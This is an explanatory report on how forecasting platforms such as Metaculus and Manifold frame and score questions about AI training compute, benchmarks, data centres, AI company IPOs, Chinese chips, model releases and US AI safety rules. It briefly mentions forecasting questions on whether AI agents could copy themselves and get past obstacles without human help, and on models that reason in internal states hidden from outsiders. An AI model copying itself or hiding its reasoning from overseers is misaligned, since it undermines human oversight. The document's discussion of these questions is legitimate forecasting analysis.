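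Forecasters care about training compute because more of it has consistently helped developers build better models, as Epoch AI's *AI scaling* explains. It also stays comparable from year to year, whereas a benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Some governments have rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, so a fixed threshold could soon cover many more models than it did at first.

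Training compute is an input, and a better model can need less of it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 4×10²⁶ FLOP to train and its stronger successor, GPT-5, about 6×10²⁵, less than a sixth as much, according to a June 2026 copy of the estimates on the web page *Power & grid demand*. Better data and training methods can make up for a smaller training run. So can letting a model compute for longer each time it answers, which isn't counted in training compute.

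### The questions and their crowds

Metaculus' *AI Training and Compute* is a question series on the cost and availability of compute and on the size and architecture of models. The questions below show the range of what Metaculus has asked on these subjects, in the series and elsewhere on the site:

- Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) asks for the record by several dates, and 77 people answered. In October 2024 the median for the date still open was 71.9 million petaFLOPS-days.
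- Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) asks for the cost in each of several years, in millions of dollars. It had 25 forecasters.
- Metaculus' *What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity* (2025) asks how much of the total a single organisation will hold on January 1, 2028. The estimate from 85 forecasters was 25.4%.
- Metaculus also asks whether a Chinese firm will place a large order for domestic AI chips before 2027. In June 2026, 70 forecasters put this at 90%.
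- The Forecasting AI Progress tournament's first question on graphics cards, one of the crowd's largest misses, had 74 forecasters. It measured performance with a test of how fast a card draws 3D graphics, which is only loosely related to how fast it trains AI.

Some related questions have very few forecasters. By June 2026, eight people had answered Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*, on how much compute the largest training run will use before world output first grows that fast. Their median was 5.5×10³⁰ FLOP, and the middle half ran from 4×10²⁸ to 10³⁹. An earlier median, from seven people, was about 15 times lower, so the forecast is too unstable to be much use for planning.

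A crowd of 28 forecasters estimated that in 2030 the largest models from non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries would differ by 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the US company xAI released in 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train. For the forecast to be right, the largest model from an authoritarian country would have to come within about 7% of Grok 4's training compute, or closer still, by percentage, to that of any larger model that follows it. That seems unlikely, and the forecast may be out of date.

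### From a forecast to a doubling time

A petaFLOPS-day is the number of operations a computer performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64×10¹⁹ FLOP. The October 2024 median of 71.9 million petaFLOPS-days is about 6.2×10²⁷ FLOP. The calculation here uses the end of 2030 because the question is due to resolve then.

To get a doubling time, divide the forecast by the size of a known training run and take the base-2 logarithm, which gives the number of doublings. Then divide the months between the two dates by that number. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, took an estimated 5×10²⁵ FLOP. The forecast is 124 times as large, or about seven doublings in 84 months, so each doubling takes 12 months. The result depends heavily on the starting point:

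| Starting point | Training compute (FLOP) | Doublings to reach the forecast | Doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.1×10²³ | 14.3 | 9 months |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 5×10²⁵ | 7.0 | 12 months |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5×10²⁶ | 3.6 | 18 months |

The doubling time gets longer down the table because actual training runs grew faster than the forecast required. *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024) found that compute grew by a factor of four to five each year from 2010 to May 2024, which means it doubled every five to six months. Starting from Gemini, the crowd expected growth at about half that speed. Even the 75th percentile of its forecast, 1.1 billion petaFLOPS-days, implies a doubling time of nearly eight months.

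Forecasters had reasons to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, calculates that on current trends the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models available at publication, and would need hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and gigawatts of electricity. Nervous investors, strict regulation, or a shortage of chips or energy could interrupt the trend.

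Still, the crowd's forecast looks much too low. It gave a 25% chance that the record at the end of 2030 would be below 6.1×10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 came close to that level more than five years early. A thousandfold increase from Grok 4 would be 80 times the crowd's median. The question closed in March 2025, so forecasters can no longer correct their predictions. A newer Metaculus question on the record, measured in FLOP, had 91 forecasters by October 2025.

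### When laboratories keep the number secret

Developers used to publish enough detail for outsiders to work out a model's training compute. As Derek Jones explains on the blog The Shape of Code, the GPT-3 paper derived its figure of 3,640 petaFLOPS-days from the model's size and the amount of text used to train it. OpenAI released no such figure for GPT-4 in 2023, and Fortune (2024) attributed much of the uncertainty in cost projections to the lack of public information about models like GPT-4.

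Questions about recent models rely on third-party estimates, mostly from Epoch AI. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* labels each figure as reported by the developer or estimated by Epoch AI. A model with neither has no value in the data, so a record-breaking training run can be missing.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 1, 2027. The answer is based on a statement from the developer or, failing that, on Epoch AI's estimate, so a forecast has to account for publication as well as training. If a forecaster is 90% sure that such a run will happen but sees only a 60% chance that the developer or Epoch AI will then publish a high enough figure in time, most of the doubt is about publication, and the right forecast is 0.9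 × 0.6 = 54%.

Estimators can also disagree about whether the event has already happened. In the June 2026 copy of Epoch AI's table, Grok 4 was still the largest run, at half the threshold. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP and names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the probable example. On that estimate, the threshold has already been passed. The two figures differ by less than a factor of three, which is small for estimates made from outside but enough to change the answer.

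Secrecy also casts doubt on one of the AI Progress tournament's results. The crowd's median forecast for the largest training run by February 14, 2023 was 57,278 petaFLOPS-days. Prieto scored it against an answer of 31,713, which made it an overestimate. But OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 by that date and didn't release it until a month later. Epoch AI has since estimated that GPT-4's training took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly 240,000 petaFLOPS-days. If that is right, the crowd's forecast was only about a quarter of the true figure.

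Even the recorded answers conflict. In October 2024 Metaculus showed a result of 321,000 petaFLOPS-days for a date on which the crowd's median had been about 17,000. Judging by that median, this was the question for January 2022, for which Prieto used an answer of 13,542. A record can't fall from 321,000 in 2022 to 31,713 a year later, so the higher figure is probably an error on the page.

A question that relies on an official source can be resolved only while that source exists. In Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), 32 people gave a 90% chance that the government would find a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP before 2026. Metaculus annulled the question on January 20, 2025, the day President Trump revoked the executive order that required developers to report training runs of that size. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 passed the threshold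 the following month, so the forecasters were probably right about the technology, although Metaculus did not score their forecast.

Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* (2020) asked what "Buck's informed prediction" of the largest training run before 2030 would be, making clear that Buck's judgement would settle the question. The plan was for a crowd to anticipate what Buck would conclude after studying the subject. The 23 forecasters had about a week, and Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous.

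### The TOP500 list

Question writers can avoid secret figures by asking about something public, such as the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which has a long history, uses a standard test and is published twice a year. But Prieto doubted, with good reason, that the list tracks AI. Its test uses high-precision arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses faster, less precise arithmetic. Owners also choose whether to submit their machines, and many companies with large AI clusters don't.

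Metaculus' *What will the mean of the year-over-year growth rate* asked how fast the combined speed of the supercomputers on the TOP500 list would grow over the three years to November 2023. The median forecast from 26 forecasters was 51.4% a year, and the answer was 38%. Someone using the list to track AI would have concluded that computing power was growing more slowly than expected. But Epoch AI, which counts AI chips directly, finds that their total computing capacity has grown by about 230% a year since 2022.

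The tournament's answers show the same difference. Between November 2021 and November 2022, the list's combined speed rose by 60%, from 3.04 to 4.86 exaFLOPS. Frontier, a new US government machine built mainly for science, accounted for 1.1 of the 1.82 exaFLOPS added. In about the same period, the largest publicly known training run more than doubled, or grew about 18-fold if GPT-4 counts. Prieto's finding that the crowd had overestimated growth in computing power was based partly on this list, since the crowd's median for the combined speed was too high on all three dates.

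Voluntary reporting also affects comparisons between countries. The crowd expected US machines to supply 38.6% of the list's performance in November 2022, but the actual share was 43.7%. Prieto recalled that China had been under-reporting its machines, so a country's share can rise because a rival has stopped submitting results.

### What a training run costs, and what companies spend

Forecasters did fairly well on the first year of the training-cost question, Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*. The median forecast was $127.7 million, with the middle half between $60 million and $214 million. The answer, $178 million, fell within that range. The median forecasts for later years were $379 million, $873 million and about $1 billion.

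The last of these is hard to interpret because the question's scale ends at $1 billion, which is too low. The tournament's long-range question on few-shot papers has the same problem. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Fortune in 2024 that compute for the largest models was growing fourfold a year while efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3, so costs roughly tripled each year. At that rate, $178 million becomes $1.6 billion in two years.

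Questions also need to define "cost". Epoch AI's projection covered hardware but left out researchers' salaries, which are large. A company may buy a cluster for billions of dollars but use it for only a few months on one model, so the purchase price can be many times the cost of the training run.

Total company spending is easier to check because listed companies report it to their investors. Fortune (2026) put the big cloud companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. Meta planned to spend up to $135 billion, up from $72 billion in 2025, and Google up to $185 billion, up from $91 billion. A $1 billion training run would be about 0.14% of the combined total. The rest pays for buildings and equipment used for many other services, including running AI models for customers. A question on capital spending would be easy to resolve, but forecasters would learn little from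 the answer about the largest training run.

### Data centres and the chips inside them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that uses satellite images, public permits and other open sources to estimate each data centre's power and computing capacity. The rival platform Good Judgment Open relies on this database for its question *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier*, whose full title includes the words "according to Epoch AI". The question concerns the largest US site planned for completion by the end of 2030. When the question opened, the largest was Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with a planned 3,328 megawatts.

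Sites already in operation are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in early November Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site was the largest, at 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

Which data centre is the largest also depends on whether size is measured by power or computing capacity. On the same day, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first by power and described Colossus 2 as the world's largest by computing capacity. A question about "the largest AI data centre" that didn't specify the measure would have two defensible answers.

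Epoch AI found that the power record had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. These are increases of 2.3 and 3.3 times a year, so computing capacity per megawatt rose by roughly 40% a year. A forecaster who used power to predict computing capacity would have to allow for that. The power trend may also be slowing. The record was 237 megawatts in August 2024, and the rise to 1,037 in November 2026 implies a doubling time of about 13 months.

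Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the total at more than 15 million, using earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. The median forecast from three people on Metaculus is 64.8 million for January 1, 2028, with a middle half from 33.5 million to 108 million. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If the 15 million roughly describes the end of 2025, two years at that rate would bring the total to about 101 million, well above the median but inside the middle half.

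The answer to the question about the largest single share, which the crowd put at 25.4%, depends heavily on whether to "hold" computing capacity means to own it or to use it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's total. But they divide it among their AI laboratories, cloud customers and other internal uses, and it's unclear whether the laboratories get even half. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025.

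H100 equivalents are also becoming a poorer guide to how much AI the world can run. Total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. Running agents depends on memory and how quickly chips exchange data, as well as calculation speed. Even a perfect forecast of the 2028 chip total could therefore mislead readers about how many agents those chips could run.

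## How are AI benchmarks and demonstrations turned into questions?

Metaculus has two series on what AI systems can do, both larger than its series on computing power. *AI Technical Benchmarks* covers scores on standard tests such as ImageNet, MATH and QuALITY. *AI Demonstrations* covers real-world feats that take both intelligence and practical skill. In mid-2026 Metaculus listed 62 questions in the first and 71 in the second, fewer than earlier counts of 66 and 74.

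On March 27, 2024, christian (2024) announced in *AI Benchmarks Series* that Metaculus was collaborating with Harvard's AI Safety Student Team on a separate series about how capable the top models would be in 2025. The series, *AI Benchmarks* (Metaculus, 2024), ran until January 1, 2025 and offered no prize money. Its questions covered tests including GPQA, a set of hard science questions; InterCode, in which a model writes code, runs it and tries again; and GAIA. Other questions were about whether AI agents could copy themselves and adapt to obstacles without human help. Eli Lifland, who posts on Metaculus as elifland, inspired the students.

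### One exam, several possible answers

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created it after models began scoring above 90% on older tests such as MMLU. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues reported that the best model scored 8% on the full set.

Metaculus opened *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) on March 18, 2025, as a question about the best AI score on the "full" exam before 2026. The median forecast was 64.6% among the first 14 forecasters. By the time 60 people had answered, it was 50.1%, with the middle half of forecasts between 38.6% and 61.6%.

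The word "full" matters because some of the exam's questions include images. About 10% need both image and text, according to *Before what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score* on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13% on the text questions alone, so it would have scored about 12% on the full exam if it had failed every image question. Under the same assumption, a system that got half the text questions right would lose five points.

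Tools can make a bigger difference. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web, reached 26.6% in early 2025, twice o3-mini's score. It also used a stronger model, so browsing explains only part of the gap.

The choice of leaderboard could determine whether the crowd looks too optimistic. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) specifies the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, and which column to read at what hour. On February 2, 2026, the top score there was 38.3%, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By that source, the answer to Metaculus's question was probably no higher than 38%, and the crowd's median was about 12 points too high. If the criteria also accepted developers' own results for models using tools, the answer could have been closer to 50%.

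Repeated attempts raise scores too. Suppose a system has a chance *p* of solving each question on one try, its tries are independent, and a question counts as solved if any of *k* tries succeeds. Its expected score is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.383, a second try would raise the expected score from 38% to 62%. Real systems gain less because they tend to fail the same questions again.

The deadline also affects the answer. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, so a deadline less than a year later could have nearly doubled the answer. The closing date affects the forecasts rather than the answer, and as with the GAIA question, people could update theirs until the last day of the year.

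Finally, the question writer has to choose the maximum of the answer scale. For one test, the crowd later put about half of its probability above 50%, a maximum that might have seemed generous in early 2025, when the record was 8%. A scale can also extend past the highest achievable score. In AI Digest's 2025 survey, some people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the theoretical maximum. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but all the models Epoch AI had run on it had together solved only 87% of the problems.

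Even a published result can change. Epoch AI first reported the survey's OSWorld result as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the forecast's error.

### When a test wears out

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Humanity's Last Exam isn't saturated yet, but its makers have already issued a refined version, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis describes it as 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, with one attempt at each. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in October 2026, which isn't comparable with Fable 5.2's 74.2% because the models, questions and tools all differ. A new forecasting question therefore has to specify which version of the exam it uses. Errors in the answer key could also make the 95% score in Manifold's question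 impossible to reach unless a model gives the same wrong answers.

Researchers can also lose interest in a test. In *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, elifland (2022) asked about the hardest questions in QuALITY. The 36 forecasters had a median of 80.6 for January 1, 2025, and the answer was 69.7. They could update their forecasts until the end, so a late surprise doesn't explain the 11-point miss. Plausibly, developers had stopped reporting scores on QuALITY while forecasters assumed the record would keep pace with AI in general. The 2030 version had a median of 96.9% from 11 people, which leaves little room for a higher forecast.

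Questions can remain unresolved after their benchmarks have stopped being useful. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) had 60 forecasters, and its *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), which is about MMLU, had 47. Both closed on June 29, 2025, but still needed an administrator to resolve them.

### How an error in the test can undo a question

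FrontierMath shows how revising a benchmark can ruin a forecasting question that is still open. In January 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, found flaws in two of the math problems in Tier 4, its hardest section. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one flaw was in the grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade the old answers. The other was in the problem itself, so it had to test the leading models on that problem again. Tier 4 had only about 50 problems, so each was worth about two percentage points.

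Epoch AI then made much larger changes. On May 11, it reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, which *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* dates to June 12, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, it fixed 12 and removed 7, leaving 43 of the original 50. If all 19 faulty problems had marked correct work as wrong, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored 62% on the old Tier 4.

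This is probably why Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 question in *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, a group of questions with a September 2026 deadline. The figures for the other questions were 91 on ARC-AGI-2, 87.4 on OSWorld Verified, which tests computer use, and 81.9 on the Vals Index, a composite of several tests. These are probably the crowd's medians rather than final results, because Metaculus already listed the same 143 forecasters in June. By October, forecasters gave about a 75% chance that the ARC-AGI-2 record before 2027 would be above 94.4, so the record had probably passed 91 by then, though not necessarily before September.

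In Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, traders gave a 57% chance to a score between 60% and 80% by the end of 2026. If Epoch AI releases an updated version of the benchmark with comparable difficulty, the new version decides the answer. This rule lets existing forecasts still count after an update, but someone has to decide whether the difficulty is comparable, and correcting faulty problems can make a test easier to score well on.

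### The Artificial Analysis question

An index that combines many tests lasts longer than any one of them because its owner can replace saturated tests. Metaculus's question about the top Artificial Analysis score on August 31, 2026 came after several such replacements. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that version 4.0 replaced three tests and ranked GPT-5.2 first with a score of 51. At the end of May, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 61, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, lmlearning.cn's Chinese copy of the leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists the same model at 56.

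| Date in 2026 | Version | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| January | 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 51 |
| May 31 | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 |
| July 17 | 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 |
| August 6 | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |

The top score rose by about two points a month from January to May. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of about 67 for August 31, or 62 after subtracting the five points that Claude Opus 4.8 lost in the revision. The last known top score before the deadline was Artificial Analysis's 63 on August 6, so the trend was a good guide for anyone who knew about the revision. A new model could still have raised the top score by the end of the month.

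Artificial Analysis revised its index on September 4, just too late to affect the question. It dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated. To make cheating harder, it also doubled the weight, to 40%, of tests whose questions or solutions it keeps private. It had held back updates to keep the index stable while developers released major models.

Forecasters disagree about what should happen when an index changes while a question is open. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about the Epoch Capabilities Index, one participant thought that a change of method should void the question. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026* uses the latest official scores, but lets the resolver adjust them or declare the result ambiguous if their meaning has changed. Voiding is simpler, but it discards the forecasts people have already made. Adjusting the scores allows the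 question to resolve, but forecasters must then predict the resolver's judgement as well as AI progress.

### Demonstrations

Demonstration questions concern whether or when an AI system will do a particular thing. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which draws on Metaculus and Manifold, gave an 81% chance that a robot would pass Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test by the end of 2028. To pass, the robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The test has no official leaderboard, so the question writer has to decide whether a person may steer the robot, how many failures are acceptable and what counts as proof, since a company could film 20 attempts and publish only the one that worked.

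Comparisons with people are especially hard to define. Metaculus annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans*, which asked when AI would beat humans at Metaculus forecasting. The question had 185 forecasters, and their median was August 2032. "Humans" could mean the average user, the whole crowd or the best professionals, and the choice can change the result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found no significant difference between a team of ten Pro Forecasters and a team of ten bots, although four of the Pros each beat every bot.

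Even a seemingly clear achievement can be hard to judge. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews one forecaster's prediction that AI would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of AI proofs, the forecaster thought the prediction had clearly failed, but found it more ambiguous on a closer look. Journals are slow, so a proof can be good enough to publish long before a journal accepts it.

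The two kinds of question overlap. *Will early 2020 AI solve at least 20% of previously unseen IQ-test* (isinlor, 2020) is about a test score, but Metaculus files it under demonstrations. The 92 forecasters gave it a 99% chance, and it resolved yes. A writer can also fix the score and ask for the date, as in Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), about the original ARC puzzles. The median forecast was July 2026, but the question resolved on December 20, 2024. Only four people in a private group had answered, so their median is weak evidence of what the wider crowd expected.

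### Which kind does the crowd judge better?

Nobody appears to have compared forecasting accuracy on the two series. Prieto found that the tournament's crowd underestimated benchmark progress, but the tournament had no category for demonstrations. In Metaculus's 2023 analysis, the crowd beat an uninformed guess by 44% on numeric AI questions and by 17% on yes/no ones. This is only weak evidence that the crowd does better on benchmarks, because the numeric group also included paper counts and stock prices. The analysis treated dates as numeric too, so many demonstration questions also belong in that group.

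AI Digest's survey allows a more direct comparison, though its respondents were not the Metaculus crowd. They forecast benchmark scores and whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models' abilities were. The median probabilities of an increase were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. OpenAI abolished a fourth category, persuasion, before the question could resolve. Three related answers are very little evidence, and a company's rating of its own models isn't quite a demonstration.

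The errors may also run in different directions. The crowd expected too much progress on the yes/no questions that Dillon examined, most of which were about developments with a deadline, but more often expected too little on benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests that the survey's respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. Benchmarks usually have a record of past scores, while there is no comparable record for tasks such as a robot making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

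## What does the crowd say about AI companies, model releases and regulation?

Many questions in three Metaculus series, *Business of AI*, *AI in China* and *AI Safety*, depend on a decision by one chief executive or one president. Forecasters can extend a benchmark's past scores, but they have no such trend for these decisions. *Business of AI* covers big technology companies, AI startups and commercial products, while *AI in China* covers Chinese laboratories, their large models and China's AI policies. Between January 2025 and mid-2026, *Business of AI* shrank from 69 questions to 63, and *AI in China* from 45 to 39. Metaculus also asks about these subjects outside the series.

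### Will OpenAI go public?

A company goes public by selling shares on a stock exchange for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). In the US, it must first register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. It can submit the form confidentially, but must publish it at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors.

The early Metaculus question *Before October 1, 2024, will OpenAI announce on the news section* would resolve as yes only if OpenAI published its plans for an IPO on that web page. Naming the page avoided arguments because an administrator could settle the question by reading it, but an announcement in a television interview wouldn't have counted. The question drew 32 forecasters and resolved as no.

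Later questions were about the filing itself. In November 2025, six people on Metaculus gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would file an S-1 before 2027. By June 5, 2026, the forecast was 87%, with 40 people predicting. On the same day, 784 people gave an 80% chance that OpenAI would "file for an IPO in 2026", which is nearly the same event.

A few days later OpenAI filed, but confidentially, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had ruled out going public in 2026 in a September interview. Chen (2026) covered the same interview in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year*. Someone who settled the question from Chen's headline would answer no, although OpenAI had already filed in June.

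The forecasts therefore concern three separate events:

| Event | What had happened by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI submits a confidential filing | Yes, in June |
| OpenAI publishes an S-1 | Not yet |
| OpenAI's shares start trading | Not yet, and almost impossible before 2027 |

The last two rows come from *When will OpenAI's shares begin trading publicly on a US stock exchange* (2026) by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters. The company's median date for the first day of trading was October 20, 2027.

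Polymarket's rules addressed the difference. According to Struct's *Will OpenAI file for an IPO by May 22 2026*, a confidential submission counted if OpenAI confirmed it or credible news outlets agreed it had happened. A filing made in time but confirmed after the deadline would not have counted, so traders had to predict the confirmation as well as the filing.

The crowd did worse on the listing than on the filing. On June 26 AI Digest showed a 70% chance that OpenAI would go public by January. If it doesn't, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.49, about twice as bad as the score for a 50% forecast. Improve the News' *Will OpenAI Complete an IPO by the End of 2026* includes an earlier report, from December 2025, that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, thought 2027 more realistic. Executives' statements are also an imperfect guide, because executives can have reasons to keep their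 plans quiet and can change their minds.

Anthropic's filing raised a similar problem. On June 1 the company disclosed that it was moving towards an IPO. Four days later 119 people gave it only a 28% chance of filing an S-1 before July. They may have assumed that only a public S-1 would count, or some may not have updated their forecasts.

In June, 12 people forecast OpenAI's 2026 revenue, with a median of $50.7 billion. FutureSearch cites a report that quarterly revenue rose to $10 billion in the third quarter. If no earlier quarter was higher, OpenAI took in at most about $30 billion in the first three quarters and would need more than $20 billion in the fourth to reach the median. The forecast therefore looks much too high. Some forecasters may have been thinking of annualized revenue, which scales the latest month or quarter up to a full year. In a fast-growing company, this figure is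 well above the revenue the company collects that year.

### Chinese laboratories and chips

The clearest success in this group was the forecast on *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). A frontier lab is one that develops AI near the leading edge. The 136 forecasters gave an 83% chance, for a Brier score of 0.03, and the question resolved yes on May 28, 2024, 19 months before the deadline.

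Questions about chips have mostly stayed open longer. Manifold's *Will a Chinese firm make a large order of domestic AI chips* gives Metaculus's definition of "large". A firm headquartered in China must place an order before 2027 for more than 20,000 AI chips designed and made there, and a credible report must confirm the order. The crowd gave this a 95% chance in 2024 (Metaculus then had 38 forecasters on the question), 99.9% in September 2025 and 90% in June 2026.

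It's odd for a forecast to fall from near certainty while the question is still open. Forecasters may have still been confident that Chinese firms were buying in such quantities but begun to doubt that anyone would report a single order that met the criteria. Buyers and chip makers can keep the size of their orders private.

Another question is whether a Chinese firm will train a frontier model mainly on Chinese chips before 2027, if a Chinese firm trains a frontier model at all. The forecast was 54% at one point in 2024 and 71% at another, the second based on 27 people's predictions in Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024). By September 2025 it was around 85%. Metaculus then asked forecasters and bots whether it would be above 85% a week later, in *Will the community prediction be higher than 85.00% on 2025-09-12* (2025), and they gave a 44% chance.

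In October 2025, 39 people estimated the chance that each of several cloud companies outside China would buy AI chips designed by a Chinese firm before 2028. They gave the French company OVH 25%, down from 27% a month earlier, and Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services 5% each. On a companion question about chips made in China, regardless of who designed them, 31 people gave OVH 29% and Azure 14%.

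The two Azure figures imply about a 9% chance that Microsoft buys chips made in China but designed elsewhere. DerMannOhneEigenschaften (2023), in *Will any of the following Western AI chip makers*, asked whether Western chip designers would use Chinese factories at all before 2033, and forecasters gave Nvidia, AMD and Google only 5% each. These forecasts are consistent only if Microsoft is quite likely to buy any such chip, or might have its own chips made in China. It is more likely that different people answered the questions and nobody checked the answers against each other.

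### When has a model been released?

In August 2025 the user exmateriae opened a Metaculus question about the release date of GPT-6. By November 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. Anyone writing a question like this has to decide in advance whether a model with an extra word in its name counts as GPT-6, and who must be able to use it before it counts as released.

Questions about release dates need to specify what kind of access counts, because developers increasingly release models in stages. In June 2026 The Information reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model. Suppose a company opens a model to selected customers on June 25 and to everyone on August 10. A question on whether the model will be released by July 1 then resolves as yes if limited access counts and as no if it doesn't. Two forecasters who expect the same schedule could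 enter 95% and 5% because they interpret "released" differently.

Another Metaculus question is about the first public release of a model that uses "neuralese recurrence". Such a model reasons by feeding its internal numerical states back into itself, so it doesn't have to write out each step in words. In October 2025 the median date from 46 forecasters was September 26, 2027, and the middle half ran from October 2026 to January 2029. A company could release such a model to the public but keep its design secret, so outsiders might not be able to tell how it reasons.

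A third question is when developers will release models trained with various multiples of GPT-4's computing power. Developers often don't disclose how much computing power they used, which complicates this question too.

Nobody appears to have published a tally of how accurate the crowd is on release dates. A useful tally would have to separate forecasts made months ahead from those made after a company began hinting at a launch.

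### The Astral Codex Ten question on AI safety law

Readers suggested every question in the 2026 contest that Metaculus runs with the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blog's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* explains that forecasts as they stood on January 17 counted toward the $10,000 prize pool. People could keep updating their forecasts all year, but later updates counted only toward the site's ordinary leaderboards.

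In late July, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* was a 21% chance that this would happen in 2026. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government and needs no vote in Congress. By then 820 people had answered the question, but the forecast may have reflected far fewer of them, because the site by default withdraws forecasts that people don't renew, and contest entrants had little reason to return after January.

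The title sounds broad, but the criteria are strict. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, a play-money market on the same question, quotes them. To resolve as yes, a law or order has to meet four conditions:

- The federal government enacts or issues it during 2026.
- It places at least one new requirement on a private organisation that develops or deploys AI models.
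- The requirement is meant to prevent material harm from a system's general capabilities or possible misuse. Examples include safety evaluations, incident reports and limits on deployment.
- The requirement applies because of how capable or general-purpose the model is. Rules for a particular application, audience or type of content don't count, and neither do rules on privacy, copyright or government purchasing.

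In early May the White House announced that it was studying an order to vet new models before release. One Manifold trader, apparently an automated program, then raised its estimate from 12% in March to 45%, because the market's criteria list mandatory evaluations. The market price had already jumped about 12 points to 31%.

President Trump signed an order on June 2 that created a voluntary framework for the most capable AI models (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026), but it gave the government no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

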